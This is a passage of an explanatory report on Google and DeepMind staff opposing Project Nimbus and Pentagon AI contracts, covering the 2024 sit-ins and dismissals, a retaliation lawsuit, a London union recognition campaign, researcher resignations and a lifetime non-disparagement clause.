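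On 16 April 2024, employees held sit-ins organised by the protest group No Tech for Apartheid at Google's offices in New York, Seattle and Sunnyvale, California. They demanded that Google cancel Nimbus and deal with what they described as the harassment and censorship of Palestinian, Arab and Muslim colleagues. In Sunnyvale, they occupied the office of Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud. Police arrested nine people in New York and Sunnyvale that evening.

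Google dismissed 28 employees the next day and more over the following week. No Tech for Apartheid put the total at about 50. Google said it dismissed them for physically obstructing colleagues' work and keeping them out of parts of the buildings, not for their opinions. The group replied that the protest was peaceful and that Google had also dismissed people who took no direct part, including some bystanders. Google said it had confirmed that everyone it dismissed was personally involved in disruptive activity inside its buildings.

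Obstruction is a plausible reason for dismissing people who refuse to leave an executive's office. It is less convincing for anyone who only stood nearby, and the public evidence doesn't show how many such people there were. But Pichai went further in a memo that week, telling all staff that Google was a business and not a place to "fight over disruptive issues or debate politics". An employee could reasonably have read that as a warning about the subject of the protest as well as its method.

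Nobody has reported that the engineer occupied a room or stopped a colleague from working, so if Google did dismiss him, it could not simply reuse its explanation from 2024.

### Skaf's lawsuit

Skaf helped plan the sit-ins and took part in New York, where she says she and others peacefully handed out leaflets and gave speeches. Her employment ended on 17 April 2024, after 15 years. She sued, and in late July 2026 Judge Jesse Furman, of the federal court in Manhattan, allowed part of her retaliation case to proceed and dismissed the rest. He was deciding which allegations could support a legal claim if true, and Google can still contest them.

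Skaf's allegations describe how Google moderated employees' speech about the war. On 12 October 2023, five days after the Hamas attack, the team that moderates Google's internal forums advised employees to avoid discussing events in Israel and Palestine, and to post only in support of their colleagues. That December, Skaf reported a message reading "Israel will prevail". The moderators left it up, apparently because its author had posted it before the new guidance. She asked whether she could post a Palestinian flag with the words "Palestine will prevail", got no answer, and posted it the next day. The moderators removed it as "disruptive" and temporarily banned her from the platform.

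Google could defend this as a neutral rule about dates, but one side's slogan stayed up and the other's came down. In March 2024 Skaf asked on a forum whether Google should cancel Nimbus to avoid "complicity in war crimes", almost the same words as the belief the DeepMind engineer now relies on. Some colleagues answered with memes, including one that accused her of supporting terrorists. The moderators removed only some of them.

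Google's assurance that it doesn't dismiss people for their opinions covers only opinions in line with its policies, so guidance to avoid a subject altogether permits very little criticism. It is unclear whether the 2023 guidance still applied in 2025, or whether managers in London followed it. Sofia Liguori's account of posts disappearing from DeepMind's channels in 2025 suggests that something similar was in force.

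Skaf has narrower grounds to sue under American law than the engineer has in Britain. Federal law doesn't generally stop a private company from dismissing someone for their politics, but it forbids retaliation against an employee who complains of racial discrimination. In March 2024, Skaf complained to Google about racial or ethnic harassment, and about a press article that published her name, photograph and workplace. She alleges that immediately afterwards Google dropped discussions about a transfer that could have led to her promotion. Winning a retaliation claim would not establish a right to protest against Nimbus.

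### The campaign for a union

DeepMind staff in London are seeking a formal right to negotiate over the same objections. On 5 May 2026 they asked management to recognise two unions, the Communication Workers Union (CWU) and Unite. The CWU said the staff wanted to end the use of Google's AI by Israel and the US military, according to Alliance News' *Google DeepMind UK staff move to unionise over military AI use* (2026).

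Both of the engineer's grievances are part of this campaign. CWU's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026) traces the campaign to Google's 2025 decision to abandon its commitments on weapons and surveillance. The workers also want an independent ethics body and a right to refuse projects on moral grounds. Steinhorn, whose article relies on union supporters, reports that much of the original motivation was the Israeli military's use of DeepMind's technology in Gaza.

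The 98% figure counts only DeepMind employees who already belonged to the CWU's technology branch and voted on whether to seek recognition, although headlines often said that DeepMind workers had voted to unionise. Union members usually want their employer to recognise their union, so the percentage is a poor guide to what their colleagues think. Google replied that staff in general had held no vote, as Nolan (2026) reports in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*.

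The other figures count the people a union would represent, whether or not they are members or support it. The CWU gives over 1,000 staff in London and Steinhorn gives 1,200. The unions' later legal application covers roughly 1,000 people in product-focused jobs, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), which summarises a WIRED report.

Google declined to recognise the unions voluntarily in May but agreed to talks through Acas, the public conciliation service. The two sides then had 20 working days to negotiate, which they could agree to extend (Muvija M, 2026, *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body*). If such talks fail, a union can apply to the Central Arbitration Committee, an independent public body that can require an employer to recognise the union.

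The unions asked the committee on 12 November to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot. John Chadfield of the CWU told WIRED that management had treated the talks as "an administrative box-ticking exercise". Tom Hewett, a DeepMind spokesperson, said the company had acted in good faith throughout and had listened to staff on both sides of the question.

Even a clear ballot win might not give the unions a say over military contracts. When the committee imposes recognition, British law requires the employer to negotiate only over pay, hours and holidays, unless the two sides agree to add other subjects. In a May statement quoted in Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026), Google described the request it had declined as one to bargain over "pay, hours and holiday". According to Steinhorn, management now argues that staff can negotiate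 only over matters like these, not over which contracts they work on. That is largely correct as a description of what the law can force Google to negotiate.

The union would still have some influence, because British law protects strikes over terms of employment and the allocation of work. A dispute about whether engineers may refuse a military project might qualify, but a strike only to make Google cancel Nimbus probably wouldn't. The right of moral refusal is therefore the most realistic of the workers' main demands, though it would let individuals opt out of the work without stopping Google from doing it.

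*Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters* (Stan, 2026) reports that Google has separately agreed to let another union, Prospect, recruit at its British offices, including King's Cross. A new law had given unions a right of access to workplaces, so the agreement is weak evidence that Google has become friendlier to them.

### Three researchers who left

Alex Turner, who worked on AI safety at DeepMind, publicly explained in July 2026 why he had resigned. Kanchwala (2026) reports in *'I Couldn't Stay In Good Conscience'* that Turner objected that Google's Pentagon agreement lacked safeguards against "killer robots" and mass surveillance, and said he had spent months urging stronger limits. When the deal became public, he called it "shameful", partly because Google had promised to change its safety filters at the government's request.

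Andreas Kirsch left in early October for similar reasons. He told the BBC that Google's oversight was too weak for it to deploy AI responsibly in military and classified settings, and that the company seemed to know little about how the Pentagon would use its models. The Chinese journalist 王 (2026) relays the interview in *我为自己的工作感到羞耻* ("I was ashamed of my work").

Liguori resigned later that month, and her reasons were closest to the engineer's. She worked on a team that looked for socially useful applications of AI, a job she told Breese she now thinks of as "building the nice face of the devil". In August 2025 she wrote to her immediate colleagues that they could not do "AI for good" without talking about Nimbus, and asked to discuss it at a team meeting. A senior manager refused. Liguori stayed for several more months, joined the union effort and signed the letter to Pichai, then stopped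 working the day after the Pentagon deal became public.

These critics don't all want the same thing. Liguori opposes Google's military work for both countries. Turner pressed for tighter conditions, and Kirsch's published complaint is about oversight, so both positions could allow some military uses under proper control. The union supporters who spoke to Steinhorn are most concerned about technology that gives armies an "unfettered" ability to automate killing, a concern that also doesn't rule out every military contract. Google could meet some of these objections by accepting enforceable limits while keeping some defence customers.

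### The lifetime ban on criticism

Liguori also made public a clause in DeepMind's contracts that banned staff for life from disparaging the company. She told Breese she had been prepared to lose her job over her activism, but "being sued by Google is different". Her interviews led colleagues in Britain to check their own contracts, and dozens joined an internal discussion in which some referred to George Orwell's *1984*, according to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026), a summary of reporting by The Washington Post.

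Google made two concessions within about two weeks of her resignation becoming public. An executive told UK staff that the company would not enforce the clause against people who had left, and a spokesperson confirmed that new contracts no longer extend the ban beyond the end of employment. IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026) reports that existing contracts did not change. By December, Google was considering amending those too, according to Steinhorn.

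Staff wanted the clause removed from the old contracts because a promise not to enforce it is easier to withdraw than a contract term, and they had already seen Google delete a published promise about weapons. The clause was weaker in law than it looked, since the Employment Rights Act 1996 voids any contract term that would prevent a worker from making a protected disclosure. But it could still keep people quiet even if Google never used it, because few engineers could judge in advance whether a particular interview would meet the Act's conditions, and a mistake could have meant a lawsuit from one of the richest companies in the world.

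Liguori's resignation therefore won a concession from Google, which the letters and sit-ins had not. Google gave up little, however, because the concession affects what former staff may say about the military work, not the work itself.

### Why protest worked in 2018 and not since

In 2018 more than 4,000 employees petitioned against Project Maven, and Google gave it up. Nothing comparable happened in 2024 or 2026.

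Part of the difference is the share of staff who signed. Google's parent company had about 85,000 employees in spring 2018, so the Maven petition had the support of nearly 5% of the workforce. By 2025 the company had more than 180,000, so even 1,000 signatures in 2026 would be about 0.5%. But the 2024 DeepMind letter also had the support of about 5% of that division, including many researchers whom Google would struggle to replace, and it led to no publicly visible change.

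Employees who spoke to Nolan also blamed layoffs and Google's curbs on internal communication. The curbs fit the evidence well, since some people who might have signed the 2026 letter never knew it existed. Layoffs are a better explanation for Google as a whole than for DeepMind. Steinhorn reports that DeepMind has had no layoffs in years and worries about losing people, which is why the union's supporters think they have leverage. They may be right, but they have not yet used that leverage collectively. The researchers who resigned in 2026 left one at a time, over several months.

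Competition also makes refusal riskier, since several rivals accepted similar Pentagon terms. When Anthropic refused, the Pentagon labelled it a "supply chain risk" and ordered the military and its contractors to stop using its products within six months. Anthropic challenged the label in court, but Google's executives had seen how the Pentagon could respond to a refusal. This helps to explain the decision in 2026, but not why Google ignored its staff over Nimbus in 2024, well before that dispute.

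The loss of the 2018 pledge is limited as an explanation in the same way. Staff could still cite the pledge when they wrote to DeepMind's leaders and when they occupied Kurian's office, but Google kept the contract.

What the protesters asked Google to give up probably matters more. In 2018 they needed it to turn down future business. Executives told staff that Maven was worth only $9 million, although leaked emails showed that they hoped it would grow, and Google could end its involvement by letting the contract run out. The protesters of 2024 were asking Google to break an agreement it had already signed. Nimbus was worth more than a hundred times as much as Maven by Google's forecast, and Google would apparently face penalties for withdrawing service.
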